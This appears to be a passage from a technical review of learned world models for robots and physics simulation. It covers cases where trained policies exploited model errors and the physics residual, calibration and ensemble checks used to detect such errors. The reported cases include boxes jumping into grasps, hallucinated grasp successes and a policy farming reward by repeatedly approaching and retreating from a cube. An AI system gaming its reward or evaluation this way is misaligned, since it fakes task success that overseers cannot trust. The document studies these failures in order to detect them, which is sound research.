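Repeated use can make an audit less reliable, but it doesn't always. If a planner draws plans at random from a fixed source until one passes, the first to pass still has an 83 percent chance of being sound, however many failed before it. That chance falls if the planner learns from the failures. It also falls if the planner collects many passing plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value, because the unsound plans among them tend to be overrated.

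Developers can cause the same problem by hand when they adjust a planner, rerun the audit, and keep each change that improves the score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates the size of the error for a change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. When noise makes such a change look like an improvement and developers keep it, the measurement is too favourable by an average of 1.53 standard deviations, so the harmful change appears to be a gain of about half a standard deviation.

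The usual remedy is to make the choice on one set of scenarios and report results on a separate set. This removes the luck from the reported score. It doesn't help with errors along the level set, because the law is the same in every scenario, and a policy that exploits a wrong bounce or a wrong friction coefficient will pass on new scenarios too. Finding those errors requires a different law or a comparison with real outcomes, preferably for the plans the optimizer chooses. *Goodhart in the Planner* compared remedies including ensembles of scorers and found that labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most.

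## Reported cases of policies exploiting impossible physics

In an early case, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent inside a learned version of a level from the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed, and a policy that relied on these tricks did badly in the real game. Adding randomness to the model's predictions made the flaws harder to exploit. An object-permanence check would presumably have flagged the vanishing fireballs but not the monsters' failure to fire, which breaks no physical law.

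Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, plotted predicted rewards against real ones. They trained a neural network on five episodes of Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and used a planner to search for the actions with the highest predicted reward. When they executed those actions in the simulator, the real rewards were much lower than the predicted ones.

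Their remedy was a second network, trained on the same data, that scores how unfamiliar a transition is. The planner then maximizes the sum over the steps of

r(s, a) − α E(s, a, s′),

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the predicted next state, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Boney and colleagues call E an energy, but only in the statistical sense that the probability density of a transition is proportional to exp(−E). It has nothing to do with joules. A fast pendulum and a slow one have the same E if both are equally common in the data, and a rare motion has a high E even if it is physically perfect.

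With the penalty, predicted and true rewards stayed close. The penalty also helped a stronger planner that used an ensemble of models trained on 300 episodes, raising its average return from 10,955 to 13,052, though the standard deviation was about 2,800 in both cases. It did not improve results on three simpler tasks with few action dimensions.

The plots show rewards, not the imagined motion, so one can only guess what a physical check would have found. The reward is mostly for forward speed, so the overrated plans probably had the runner going too fast. If the runner gained more energy than its motors supplied, the one-sided energy check would have caught it. If the model instead had the feet grip where real feet would slip, the extra speed would have come from motor work that should have been lost to friction, and the plan would have passed the check.

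### Objects that move by themselves

*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest recent case. The task was for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box that had a soft handle and lift it off a table. The world model was a video generator with 1.4 billion parameters, modelled on Dreamer 4 and trained at first on 16.5 hours of unstructured play with the real robot. A smaller latent model supplied the gradients for improving the policy. A classifier provided the reward by scoring each frame on whether it looked like part of a demonstration of the task. A frame with the box in the robot's hand could therefore earn a reward regardless of how the box got there.

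The policy exploited the world model's impossible physics in two ways. In one rollout, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

Amigo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find policies that exploited the model, then ran those policies on the real robot and recorded what the box did. They also explored the model with a virtual-reality headset to find regions it predicted badly. Seven rounds of this produced 4.4 hours of new data. After each round, they fine-tuned the model on the play data and everything collected so far, and trained a new reward classifier. In the published comparisons, the box no longer jumps or slides in the fine-tuned model.

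The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 trials. It's unclear how much the patching contributed, because there is no matching success rate for a policy trained in the unpatched model. A policy that only imitated demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. A policy trained in the same world model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, succeeded in only 1 of 10, either because it exploited remaining errors or because it had learned too little.

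Nobody ran a physical check on these rollouts, so the numbers here are illustrative. If the box jumps 30 cm between two frames 0.1 seconds apart, its apparent speed is 3 m/s, and a simple limit on how far an object can move per frame would catch the jump. Counting objects would miss it because every frame contains exactly one box.

The sliding box is harder to catch. At 0.2 m/s it has 0.01 J of kinetic energy, while raising a 4 kg robot arm by 20 cm takes about 8 J, so an energy balance for the whole scene would miss it. A force balance for the box alone would work better. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, a box moving at 0.2 m/s stops within 7 mm if nothing pushes it, so it can't slide steadily for 10 cm untouched. But the check only works if there is evidence that nothing is touching the box, and a camera on the robot's head may not show this if the hand is in the way.

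A policy can also collect unearned reward without impossible physics. In the same project, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal, and PPO produced a policy that repeatedly approached the cube and backed away, collecting a small reward each time. A real robot could do this, so no physical check would flag it. Lengthening the training episodes from 64 to 128 steps gave a PPO policy good enough to deploy, though it reached the goal in only 40 percent of real trials.

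Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rollback* that objects moved without cause in a model of tabletop curling. Their method rewinds a video world model to an earlier moment in a recorded attempt, tries other actions from there, and trains the policy on which ones led to success. Meanwhile, they keep retraining the model on new episodes from the real robot. To see what the retraining changed, they replayed the recorded actions of 64 real curling episodes in both the original and the retrained model.

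In one episode the first stone came to rest at the centre of the target. The original model moved it to the edge and left it there, then brought the second stone into the target while the real one was still sliding. The retrained model made neither mistake. Over all 64 episodes its average pixel error was 13.0, against 19.5 for the original, but this comparison favours the retrained model because those episodes were part of its training data.

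A momentum check would probably have caught the first stone's movement, since a stone at rest can't start sliding unless something pushes it. The second stone's early arrival would have been much harder to detect. A slightly faster release or a slightly smoother table would produce the same motion, so a check could reject it only with accurate values for the release speed and the table's friction.

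Retraining also seems to have improved results on the real robot:

| Task | Trials per policy | Success, original model kept | Success, model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing blocks from a Jenga tower | 150 | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Tossing a ball into a bucket | 90 | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| Tabletop curling | 135 | 52.6% | 64.4% |

The difference for the tower is smaller than its standard error of about 5 points, and the other two differences are each about twice their standard errors. Before any training in the world model, the policy scored 25.6 percent at tossing and 51.1 percent at curling, so training in the original model hardly improved it on either task. This is consistent with exploitation, but also with model errors that merely made the training signal noisy, and Luo and colleagues don't distinguish between the two.

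### A block that should have fallen

Luo and colleagues also give the hypothetical example of a block that stays upright when it should topple, which the search could then count as a success. Most of the checks that would catch a jumping box would miss this error.

A block 7.5 cm tall and 2.5 cm wide, standing on end, must fall if it tilts by more than about 18 degrees, because its centre of mass passes the edge it is resting on. If a rollout shows the block motionless at 25 degrees, its energy is constant, its momentum is zero, it hasn't vanished, and it overlaps nothing, so checks on those properties find no problem. A check that compares vertical forces also finds no problem if it calculates the table's upward push from the motion, because a push equal to the block's weight explains why the block isn't accelerating.

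The error shows up only in the rotation. The weight acts about 4.5 mm beyond the supporting edge, so the block should start to turn and tilt about another 6 degrees within a tenth of a second. An angular momentum budget would detect this error if the block's shape, its tilt and the position of the edge were known. Near the tipping point, though, a difference of a few millimetres can change whether the block should fall, and measurements from video may not be that accurate.

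### Grasps that succeed only in the rollout

In most false successes in robot video models, the gripper closes and lifts the object, although the same grasp would fail on the real robot. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, found that such "hallucinated success" was the most common failure of video models trained on human demonstrations. They attribute it to the demonstrations mostly being successful, so the model sees few missed grasps and tends to turn a near miss into a success.

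A robot collected 30 hours of play on its own, including overnight, with one AI model proposing tasks and another attempting them. On clips of missed grasps, a model trained on 6 hours of this play had a perceptual error of 0.066, compared with 0.080 for one trained on 6 hours of demonstrations. On successful grasps, the errors were almost equal, at 0.082 for play and 0.084 for demonstrations.

Yin and colleagues took policies trained on five to ten demonstrations and trained them further by reinforcement learning inside the world models, testing each checkpoint in 20 trials on the real robot. Training in the play-based model raised the real success rate by up to 65 percent. In the demonstration-based model, training became unstable as the policy began to exploit failures that the model wrongly predicted as successes, and the real success rate fell.

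In several runs with the demonstration-based model, the policy exploited the model by learning actions that scored well there but made no sense in reality, yet it often still worked on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that these actions applied to situations that never arose outside the model. They also saw long training slowly lower real success while the predicted score kept rising, and they recommend using real trials to decide when to stop training.

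The physical checks would catch some of these errors and miss others. A check on contact and gravity would catch a carrot that rises while the gripper is visibly beside it, because nothing is holding the carrot up. An energy check would miss it, because lifting a 60 g carrot by 10 cm takes only 0.06 J, which the arm's motors could easily have supplied. If the model moves the carrot 1 cm into the fingers during one 0.2-second step, the implied speed is only 5 cm/s, so the motion looks plausible.

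The hardest case for a check is a grip that should slip. Two fingers that each squeeze a carrot weighing 0.6 N with a force of 1 N can hold it only if the friction coefficient is at least 0.3. If the real coefficient is 0.25 but the model behaves as if it were 0.35, the carrot stays in the gripper in the rollout and drops in reality. Both outcomes obey the laws of mechanics, so a check can detect the error only if it is given the real friction coefficient.

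*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The world model was a video generator with about 5 billion parameters, and a small classifier used the predicted frames to determine whether the task had succeeded. The main example is a grasp that succeeds in the rollout but fails when the robot carries it out. During training on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the success rate inside the world model could keep rising while the success rate in the evaluation environment lagged behind.

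They made three changes. The model always receives the episode's first real frame, so that the scene doesn't drift. Some rollouts start from recorded moments just before the critical part of a task, leaving fewer steps for errors to build up. After a first phase of training, the improved policy collects new episodes for retraining the model. After retraining, the two success rates moved closer together.

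Jiang and colleagues tested the last two changes on two groups of LIBERO tasks, where the starting policy succeeded 50.0 percent of the time. Training in a model built from 1,500 of that policy's episodes raised success to 75.8 percent. Adding 1,000 more episodes from the same policy raised it only to 77.5 percent, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5 percent. Without the rollouts that start near critical moments, the result was 79.7 percent. Most of the gain came before the model was retrained, so training in a flawed model was still useful.

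The full method raised average success from 51.1 to 80.0 percent on one real robot arm and from 15.5 to 28.9 percent on another. A follow-up, *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), reports that jerky exploratory actions make the predictions worse. It uses smoother exploration and trains each stage of a long task separately, which raised success at packaging a phone from 30 to 75 percent. Other developers reduce the reward for rollouts that appear hallucinated.

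A physical check would presumably have caught only some of the problems these repairs addressed. When Jiang and colleagues left out the fixed first frame, objects drifted and disappeared in long rollouts, which an object-permanence check can detect. A grasp that holds when it should slip would have passed the physical check, and real episodes from the current policy are a more promising way to correct that error.

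### Repair from judgements of plausibility

Because collecting real episodes can be slow or dangerous, *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people which of two imagined transitions looks more realistic and training the world model on their answers. Its example is a maze in which one rollout reaches the goal in 3 steps by passing through a wall and another takes 7 steps around it. A person asked which rollout does the task better might choose the shortcut and so reinforce the exploit, but would choose the longer route if asked which is more realistic.

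The training rule uses the model's own probabilities. If ℓ(A) is the log-probability that the model gives to rollout A, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A))).

Suppose an agent walks into a wall, and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the agent passing through and 0.3 to it staying put. The formula predicts that a person will find staying put more realistic a third of the time. If the person labels staying put as more realistic, training raises its probability relative to passing through. To reduce the number of labels needed, the method collects them mostly for states where several separately trained models' predictions differ.

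In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. The same number of labels on randomly chosen states gave 93.2 percent. Labels are much less informative than real data, though, and training a model from scratch took about a million of them to match the results from roughly 1,000 recorded transitions. The labels also came from a program that knew the true dynamics, so it is still unknown how well the method works with human judgements.

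The experiments also did not test whether a planner could still exploit the repaired model. A 10 by 10 maze with four possible moves per cell has at most 400 transitions, so a 2.8 percent error rate leaves up to 11 wrong ones. Consistent with the exploitation theorem, a planner may need only one of these to exploit the model.

An explicit impenetrability check would catch the same errors at maze walls without any labels, if it had a map. Energy and momentum checks would be useless because a grid maze has neither. People have the advantage when a rollout breaks a rule that nobody has written down, but they are unlikely to do better than a physics residual on errors that look normal, such as a carrot held by slightly too much friction.

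### How often it happens, and what goes unnoticed

None of these reports gives both the number of policies trained and the number that exploited the model, so we can't calculate a rate from them. Amigo and colleagues searched for exploits on purpose and found enough for seven rounds of data collection, but a deliberate search provides little evidence about ordinary training. The published cases are also biased, because most come from papers that present a remedy, and researchers presenting a remedy have a reason to choose the most striking examples of the problem.

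It is also unclear which cases should count as exploitation. Bhamidipaty and colleagues illustrate the dangers of incorrect dynamics with a robotaxi that kept driving because it had failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it. This was a serious modelling error, but nothing in their description suggests that optimization had favoured the error, so it isn't exploitation in the sense used here.

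Developers mainly find exploits by seeing something absurd in a rollout or by finding that a policy does worse on the real robot than in the model. Watching rollouts is more likely to reveal errors like the jumping box than errors like the wrong friction coefficient. Physical checks would also catch errors like the jumping box, so the published cases may make these checks look more useful than they are. Comparing the policy's performance on the robot and in the model misses harmless exploits, like those in some of Yin and colleagues' runs, and can't always distinguish an exploit from an ordinary failure to learn.

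Luo and colleagues replayed eight failed attempts at the block tower five times each, and their reward model did not mistake any of the 40 predicted failures for a success. Even if the 40 rollouts were independent, this result would be compatible with a true error rate of about 7 percent, and because they came from only eight attempts, they are weaker evidence than 40 independent ones. At an error rate of 5 percent, a search that tries 20 failing alternatives will on average find one that the reward model scores as a success. The replays also used actions that the robot had already taken, whereas the search favours actions that the reward model scores highly.

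## Controlled tests of physics residuals as warnings of error

Nobody computed a physics residual for the exploits in the previous section, so those cases can't show how often a large residual comes with a large error. Measuring that requires many predictions, both accurate and inaccurate, with known correct outcomes. Most such tests come from fluid dynamics, where engineers train networks to replace slow numerical solvers and can run the solver to get the correct outcome.

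### Ranking predicted air flows

For NeuroForge, Jabbary and Ghanavati used AirfRANS, a public collection of about 1,000 simulated air flows around wing cross-sections. They trained networks on 800 cases to predict velocity, pressure and turbulence on a grid of 128 by 128 points, and tested them on the other 200. The flows are steady, meaning they don't change over time, so each prediction is a single field rather than a rollout, and errors can't build up over successive steps.

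The residual measures how far a predicted flow is from satisfying three equations. One requires as much air to leave each small region as enters it. The other two, one for each direction, balance the momentum of the moving air against pressure and viscous friction. Averaging the imbalance over the whole field gives one number per case. Jabbary and Ghanavati ranked the test cases by this number and by true error, then compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

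| Network | Rank correlation of residual and error | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier network on a grid | 0.40 | 3 |
| Transolver, an attention network | 0.61 | 5 |
| MeshGraphNet, a graph network | 0.85 | 3 |

If residuals and errors were jointly normally distributed, the case with the larger residual would also have the larger error in about 64, 72 and 83 percent of pairs respectively, compared with 50 percent by chance.

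A less accurate network can have a higher correlation. MeshGraphNet's errors vary widely from case to case, which makes them easier to rank. Adding a learned correction to the grid network raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.83 but more than doubled the squared error in vertical velocity.

The 0.40 also comes from a network trained with the residual in its loss. The same architecture trained without it reached 0.61. This fits the argument that a residual is a weaker check once it has been optimized, but the two networks also made different errors. The network trained without the residual was more accurate in the body of the flow and less accurate at the wing's surface.

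AUROC is the more useful measure for deciding which predictions to reject. It is the probability that a score ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With the worst tenth of cases counted as bad, the residual had an AUROC of 0.87. Ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of five separately trained networks, had an AUROC of 0.89. Combining the two rankings gave 0.905.

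The combination looks more valuable for discarding predictions. Discarding the 10 percent of cases with the worst combined scores lowered the average error from 0.40 to 0.35 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the errors. The residual alone achieved 67 percent, but it requires much less computation. It takes about 1 millisecond per case on one processor thread, compared with 3.8 seconds for the prediction and its correction. Running five networks takes almost five times as much computation as running one.

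The residual is much worse at showing where in a field the error lies. The rank correlation between residual and error at each grid point was only about 0.2, and averaging over patches of 16 by 16 points raised it to about 0.3. The correlation for whole cases varied outside the training range. For the grid network, it fell to 0.31 on wing angles absent from the training data but was 0.75 on new flow speeds. For a separate network trained on slow, smooth flow around circles, squares and rhombuses, it was 0.77 on bodies larger than any in the training data.

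All of these were ordinary test cases. No optimizer had searched for wing shapes that the network gets wrong, so the results are weak evidence about the cases a planner would pick.

### Why lowering the residual may not lower the error

If a large residual warns of a large error, it seems natural to correct a prediction by reducing its residual. Jabbary and Ghanavati trained a second network to correct the first one's predictions toward the true solutions, and measured both quantities as they applied more correction steps:

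| Correction steps | Residual | Squared error, horizontal velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 3.92 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 2.44 |
| 15 | 0.62 | 2.58 |

The error fell by more than 40 percent in three steps and then rose slightly, while the residual rose throughout. A developer who chose the prediction with the lowest residual would have kept the uncorrected one, which had the largest error. The sweep used a single trained network, so the exact figures may not hold for other networks.

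The residual could show that a prediction was bad, but giving it to the corrector as an input didn't help fix the prediction. On Transolver, correction lowered the squared errors by 8 to 25 percent, and a version of the corrector with the residual inputs set to zero did as well or slightly better in all five training runs.

This experiment shows that the error can fall while the residual rises. It doesn't test what happens when a corrector minimizes the residual directly. For that, Jabbary and Ghanavati offer a proof, which they call the residual-floor theorem. Let u* be the true solution on the grid and e the error of a prediction. For small errors, the residual of the prediction is approximately

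R(u* + e) ≈ r* + L e,

where r* is the residual of the true solution, the "floor", and L describes how the residual responds to an error.

Suppose, in one dimension, that a perfect prediction has a residual of r* = 0.2 and that the residual changes by L = 2 per unit of error. A prediction with an error of 5 then has a residual of 10.2, and one with an error of 1 has a residual of 2.2, so the residual ranks them correctly. But the residual is zero at an error of −0.1, so if a prediction starts with an error of −0.05, reducing its residual to zero doubles its error. The less the residual responds to errors, the further this false optimum is from the perfect prediction. With L = 0.1, it is at an error of −2.

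The residual is therefore informative when errors are large compared with the floor and misleading when they are small. Some errors also leave the residual unchanged at any size, by the level-set argument given earlier. For example, adding the same amount to the pressure everywhere does not change the residual, because the equations contain only pressure differences.

In AirfRANS, even the reference solutions had a high average residual of 0.19, partly because the grid is too coarse for the thin layer of slow air next to the wing. Air moving at the same speed everywhere, as if there were no wing, has a residual of exactly zero. One trained network's predictions had lower residuals than the reference solutions in 160 of 200 cases, so reducing those residuals would have moved them further from the reference value.

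The residual left out the requirement that air be still at the wing's surface, which uniform flow violates. Adding that requirement didn't help at any weight. On such a coarse grid, even the reference solution has moving air next to the surface, and the uniform flow violated the requirement slightly less than the reference solution did.

Other correctors do reduce error by reducing a residual. Jabbary and Ghanavati cite PhysicsCorrect, by Huang and Perdikaris, which adjusts each step of a rollout to reduce its residual, with a reported reduction in error of up to a hundredfold. According to Jabbary and Ghanavati, such methods work when the residual is zero or nearly zero at the true solution. This happens when the residual uses the same equations and grid as the solver that produced the data, and the grid is fine enough. In the example above, the residual is lowest at zero error when r* =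 0.

A residual can also help vet corrections from another source. Jabbary and Ghanavati tested a rule that accepts a correction only if it doesn't raise the residual, and otherwise tries a smaller version of it. On the corrected Transolver, the rule found an acceptable step in 99.8 percent of cases, and the step lowered the true error in 89 percent of them, by a median of 5.8 percent. The proposals came from a corrector trained on true solutions, so the corrector may account for much of the improvement.

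*Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (2026) also separates the two uses of the residual. Its networks receive the residual as an input at each correction step but are trained to match true solutions. Adding the residual to the training loss did not make them more accurate.

### From a ranking to an error band

A ranking shows which predictions to distrust but not how wrong they may be. Split-conformal calibration adds a numerical bound, using a set of cases whose true outcomes are known. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) sets out the basic version, which has four steps:

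1. Set aside calibration cases that played no part in training.
2. Compute a score for each case, such as the absolute difference between prediction and truth.
3. Sort the scores and choose a cutoff q. For 90 percent coverage with 99 cases, q is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus q.

If the new case is of the same kind as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the 99 existing scores. In 90 of those positions it is no larger than q, which gives the guarantee. This argument doesn't depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

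Suppose someone records 99 real pendulum swings, compares each with a model's prediction, and finds that the 90th smallest speed error is 0.4 m/s. A new prediction of 3.5 m/s then gets a band from 3.1 to 3.9 m/s. Bands made this way should contain the true speed about 90 percent of the time, but that is an average over all swings, so coverage could be 99 percent for small swings and 60 percent for large ones.

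To make the band wider for harder cases, one can divide each error by an estimate of its likely size before sorting, then multiply q by the new case's estimate. Jabbary and Ghanavati used ensemble disagreement as the estimate. Their 90 percent bands for pressure contained the true value 89.9 percent of the time on average over 20 random splits of the 200 test cases into calibration and test halves.

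*Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) instead uses the physics residual to scale its prediction bands. It divides the error by 1 + λ|R|, where R is the residual and λ sets its influence, so predictions that violate the equations more get wider bands. If the residual is a poor predictor of error, the widths of the bands won't match the actual errors well, but the bands will still cover the truth at the specified average rate.

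The guarantee fails when the new cases differ from the calibration cases, as a planner's chosen plans usually do. Jabbary and Ghanavati observed a milder version of this failure when they applied bands calibrated on a network's raw predictions to the corrected ones. Where the correction had increased the pressure error, coverage fell from 86 to 78 percent. Recalibrating on the corrected predictions raised it to 83 percent, though these figures are rough because there were only 15 test cases.

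Having the right overall distribution of predictions is not enough either. *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* gives a counterexample to an earlier version of its own theorem about chains of predictions. In the counterexample, the true values are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and stay constant over time. A model that turns x into 3 − x also produces values spread evenly between 1 and 2, but almost every prediction is wrong, and coverage can fall to zero.

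### Coverage without true outcomes

Obtaining true outcomes can take a lot of resources, so Gopakumar and colleagues use the residual itself as the score. They can set a separate threshold for each grid point, or set a joint threshold for the whole prediction and send any prediction whose residual exceeds it to a conventional solver.

They tested the method on networks that predict waves, fluids and magnetized plasma. The target was 95 percent coverage, first for starting conditions like those in training and then for a different range:

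| System | Increase in mean error outside the training range | Residual coverage, inside | Residual coverage, outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | about 140-fold | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| Fluid flow | about 35-fold | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Magnetized plasma | about 21-fold | 95.5% | 95.7% |

The predictions became far less accurate, but coverage hardly changed. This can happen because the threshold applies only to residuals and rises as the network gets worse.

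Gopakumar and colleagues report that an ensemble's error bands contained only 31 percent of the true values for fluid flow outside the training range, which shows that the ensemble was overconfident. This figure is not comparable to the residual method's 95.6 percent, which does not measure whether the predicted flow was right.

Turning these thresholds into bounds on physical quantities such as velocity would mean working backwards through the equations, which Gopakumar and colleagues describe as difficult and often computationally intensive. By the residual-floor theorem, even the true solution has a nonzero residual on a coarse grid, so bounds from a perfect conversion would still be centred on the wrong field.

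The thresholds can still be used to roughly compare networks, since better-trained networks had tighter thresholds. In the wave tests, the residual also revealed noise in regions that should have been still, even though the prediction looked accurate.

### Residuals during a rollout

*Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026) separates the new error at each step of a rollout from the error carried over from earlier steps. Let F be the true one-step dynamics, F̂ the model's version, x the true state and x̂ the predicted one. The error after the next step is

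[F̂(x̂) − F(x̂)] + [F(x̂) − F(x)].

The first bracket is the error the model adds in this step, and the second is how the true dynamics change the error already present. A residual that compares successive states with the equations of motion measures something close to the first bracket, but it can't measure the second because that requires the true state. If a model makes one bad step and then follows the laws of motion perfectly, the residual returns to zero while the error remains.

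Models can also rank differently on the two brackets. In almost all the tests of one pair of networks, the network with the larger accumulated one-step error had the more accurate rollouts. Choosing the network with the smaller residual would probably have meant choosing the less accurate one.

*When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) tested 14 networks that each replaced part of a larger simulation. Among networks of the same general type, one-step error was almost uncorrelated with how long the simulation ran before failing (rank correlation −0.04). This was the true one-step error, so even a residual that estimated it perfectly would not have identified the networks whose simulations ran longest.

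Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025), in *ANCHOR*, address the problem by accumulating residuals over time. At each step they divide the size of the residual by the size of the predicted field, giving r, and update a running average:

η(t) = a r(t) + (1 − a) η(t − 1).

When η exceeds a threshold, a conventional solver runs the simulation for a fixed number of steps, for example ten, and then the network resumes. The threshold falls over time because the simulated fields fade.

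In one rollout of a simple fluid equation, η had a correlation of 0.997 with the true error over time, compared with 0.744 for the raw residual. For the other five equations, which cover fluids, heat and mixtures that separate, the correlations in the example rollouts were between 0.985 and 0.994. These correlations are much higher than those for steady air flows, but this is an easier test because it compares moments within one rollout rather than different cases. The error usually grows with time, so the step number alone would also correlate strongly with it.

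The way the running average η is calculated favours this result. For two of the equations, Roy and colleagues set a to 0.001, so after 150 steps the first residual still has 86 percent of the weight of the newest. This makes η close to a running total, which rises almost regardless of how the individual residuals behave.

The stronger evidence is that the corrections worked. In the most computationally demanding example, a two-dimensional fluid, handing over to the solver twice cut the network's peak error by about two thirds. The solver alone took about 1,490 seconds, the network alone 0.9 seconds, and the combination 817 seconds. For the simplest equation, the combination was slower than the solver alone. A useful control would call the solver equally often at fixed intervals, to show how much using the residual to time the calls contributes.

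The solver can help even though it starts from the network's wrong state, because these systems are dissipative, meaning that differences between nearby states shrink over time. If they shrink by 5 percent per step, ten exact solver steps remove about 40 percent of the existing error. A frictionless pendulum isn't dissipative, so if a network has given it 1.2 J too much energy, a perfect solver will preserve the surplus indefinitely. Roy and colleagues restrict their claims to dissipative systems, and it isn't known how well the method would work for chaotic ones.

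Even in a dissipative system, errors in a conserved quantity don't fade. Roy and colleagues show this for heat spreading along a bar whose ends are joined, so no heat can escape. Hot and cold spots even out, but the average temperature stays the same. If the network adds 0.01 degrees to the average at each of 50 steps, the bar ends up half a degree too warm, and further solver steps won't remove the excess. The step-by-step residual is zero while the solver runs, and η falls as the earlier residuals lose weight. Comparing total heat with its starting value would still show the whole surplus, so the two checks are worth running together.

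### Whether imagined pushes describe the right object

The checks above can miss a wrong friction coefficient, as with the carrot in the previous section, unless they are given the real one. *IMPLY* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) infers such values from several rollouts and tests whether they match the object on the table.

In their set-up, a puck strikes a box at a known speed and the box slides some distance. Many pairs of mass and friction are compatible with a single slide, but slides at several speeds narrow them down to one pair. Mehta and Baviskar ran 9,975 simulations in MuJoCo to tabulate the slide distance for different speeds, masses and friction coefficients. They then have the world model generate rollouts of pushes at five speeds and search the table for the pair that best fits all five slides. The disagreement score is the typical remaining mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale,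 and it is near zero if one pair fits every rollout.

A model can get a low score while describing the wrong object. If it ignores the box and always predicts the typical slide for each speed, its rollouts all describe the same typical box and agree perfectly. This is a version of the earlier problem with estimating a mass from the rollout under test. Mehta and Baviskar address it by including two observed pushes of the actual box in the fit. The mass and friction must then explain both the imagined and the observed slides, and those of the typical box usually can't.

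They tested the score on 200 objects with four artificial models whose faults they had chosen:

| Artificial model | Actual error (log scale) | Score, rollouts only | Score with two real pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True physics | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Mass and friction change between rollouts | 0.368 | 0.310 | 0.276 |
| Ignores the object | 0.368 | 0.006 | 0.165 |
| Object never moves | 6.516 | 4.715 | 4.114 |

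An error of 0.368 means that the predicted slide is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4. The score separated the model that ignores the object from the one with true physics with an AUROC of 0.70 without the real pushes and 1.00 with them. The 1.00 depends on almost exact measurements of the slides, and it fell to 0.78 with random measurement errors of about 20 percent.

Mehta and Baviskar then tested an actual world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts how a latent state changes in response to a robot's actions. They adapted it to the scene with 1,500 training episodes and trained a simple readout to convert its latent states into distances. When the model received recordings of two pushes of the correct object, its average predicted slide for each object correlated at 0.91 with the true slide. The correlation was 0.05 when the recordings showed a different object.

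The score from rollouts alone didn't reliably differ between models with the correct recordings and models with the wrong ones. It was lower with the correct recordings for 52 percent of objects, which is about chance. When the fit included the real pushes, the score was lower with the correct recordings for 73 percent of objects. The correlation between this score and the rollouts' actual error was 0.92 with the correct recordings and 0.99 with the wrong ones, compared with 0.33 and 0.12 for the score from rollouts alone.

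These correlations are high partly because the score is calculated from most of the information needed to predict the true slides. The true slides came from the same simulator as the table, and the two real pushes constrain the box's mass and friction. Anyone with the table and those pushes could estimate the next slide without a world model. The method would be more useful in scenes where a simulator covers only part of what the world model predicts, but Mehta and Baviskar haven't tested it in such a scene.

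The score was useful for choosing between rollouts. For each of 300 objects, Mehta and Baviskar compared predictions made with the correct recordings, with the wrong recordings and with no recordings. Choosing the set with the lowest score gave an average log error of 0.306, almost as good as the 0.303 from always choosing the most accurate set. Choosing only by agreement among the rollouts gave 0.463.

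The method needs a known simulator, and any error in the simulator becomes an error in the score. It has been tried on only one type of contact, a puck striking a box. A grasp or a rolling object would need a different table. The robot must also be able to push the object before relying on the model.

All the results for a learned model come from one architecture. Mehta and Baviskar also adapted Cosmos-Predict2, a video generator, but didn't score its rollouts because it hadn't learned to respond to the action. The box in those rollouts slid 26 mm at every commanded speed, while the real distances ranged from 26 to 159 mm.

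## Controlled tests inside latent world models

The air-flow networks output velocity and pressure, so Jabbary and Ghanavati could substitute the predictions directly into the equations of motion. A Dreamer agent predicts a vector of a few hundred numbers, none of them labeled as a position or a speed. Developers who want a warning signal for such a model usually use ensemble disagreement, which doesn't require any physics.

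### Disagreement as a penalty and a stopping rule

The method comes from models of measured states such as joint angles. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues explain in *Biased Dreams* (2026) that each network in the ensemble predicts an average next state and a spread around it. The spread represents randomness in the environment, and the differences between networks represent epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or imperfect learning. If five networks all put a pendulum's next speed between 3.1 and 3.2 m/s, the training data probably determined the answer. If their predictions range from 2.4 to 4 m/s, they are extrapolating. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, though, because networks trained on the same data can share an error.

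Four methods made ensembles standard in model-based reinforcement learning. PETS (2018) spreads each plan's rollouts across the ensemble and averages the rewards, so one network's mistake can't decide a plan's score. MBPO (2019) starts short rollouts from recorded states, which leaves errors little time to build up. MOPO (2020) is for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. It replaces the reward for an imagined step with

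r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u is the ensemble's uncertainty about taking action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. MOReL (2020) ends a rollout, with a low reward, when disagreement passes a threshold.

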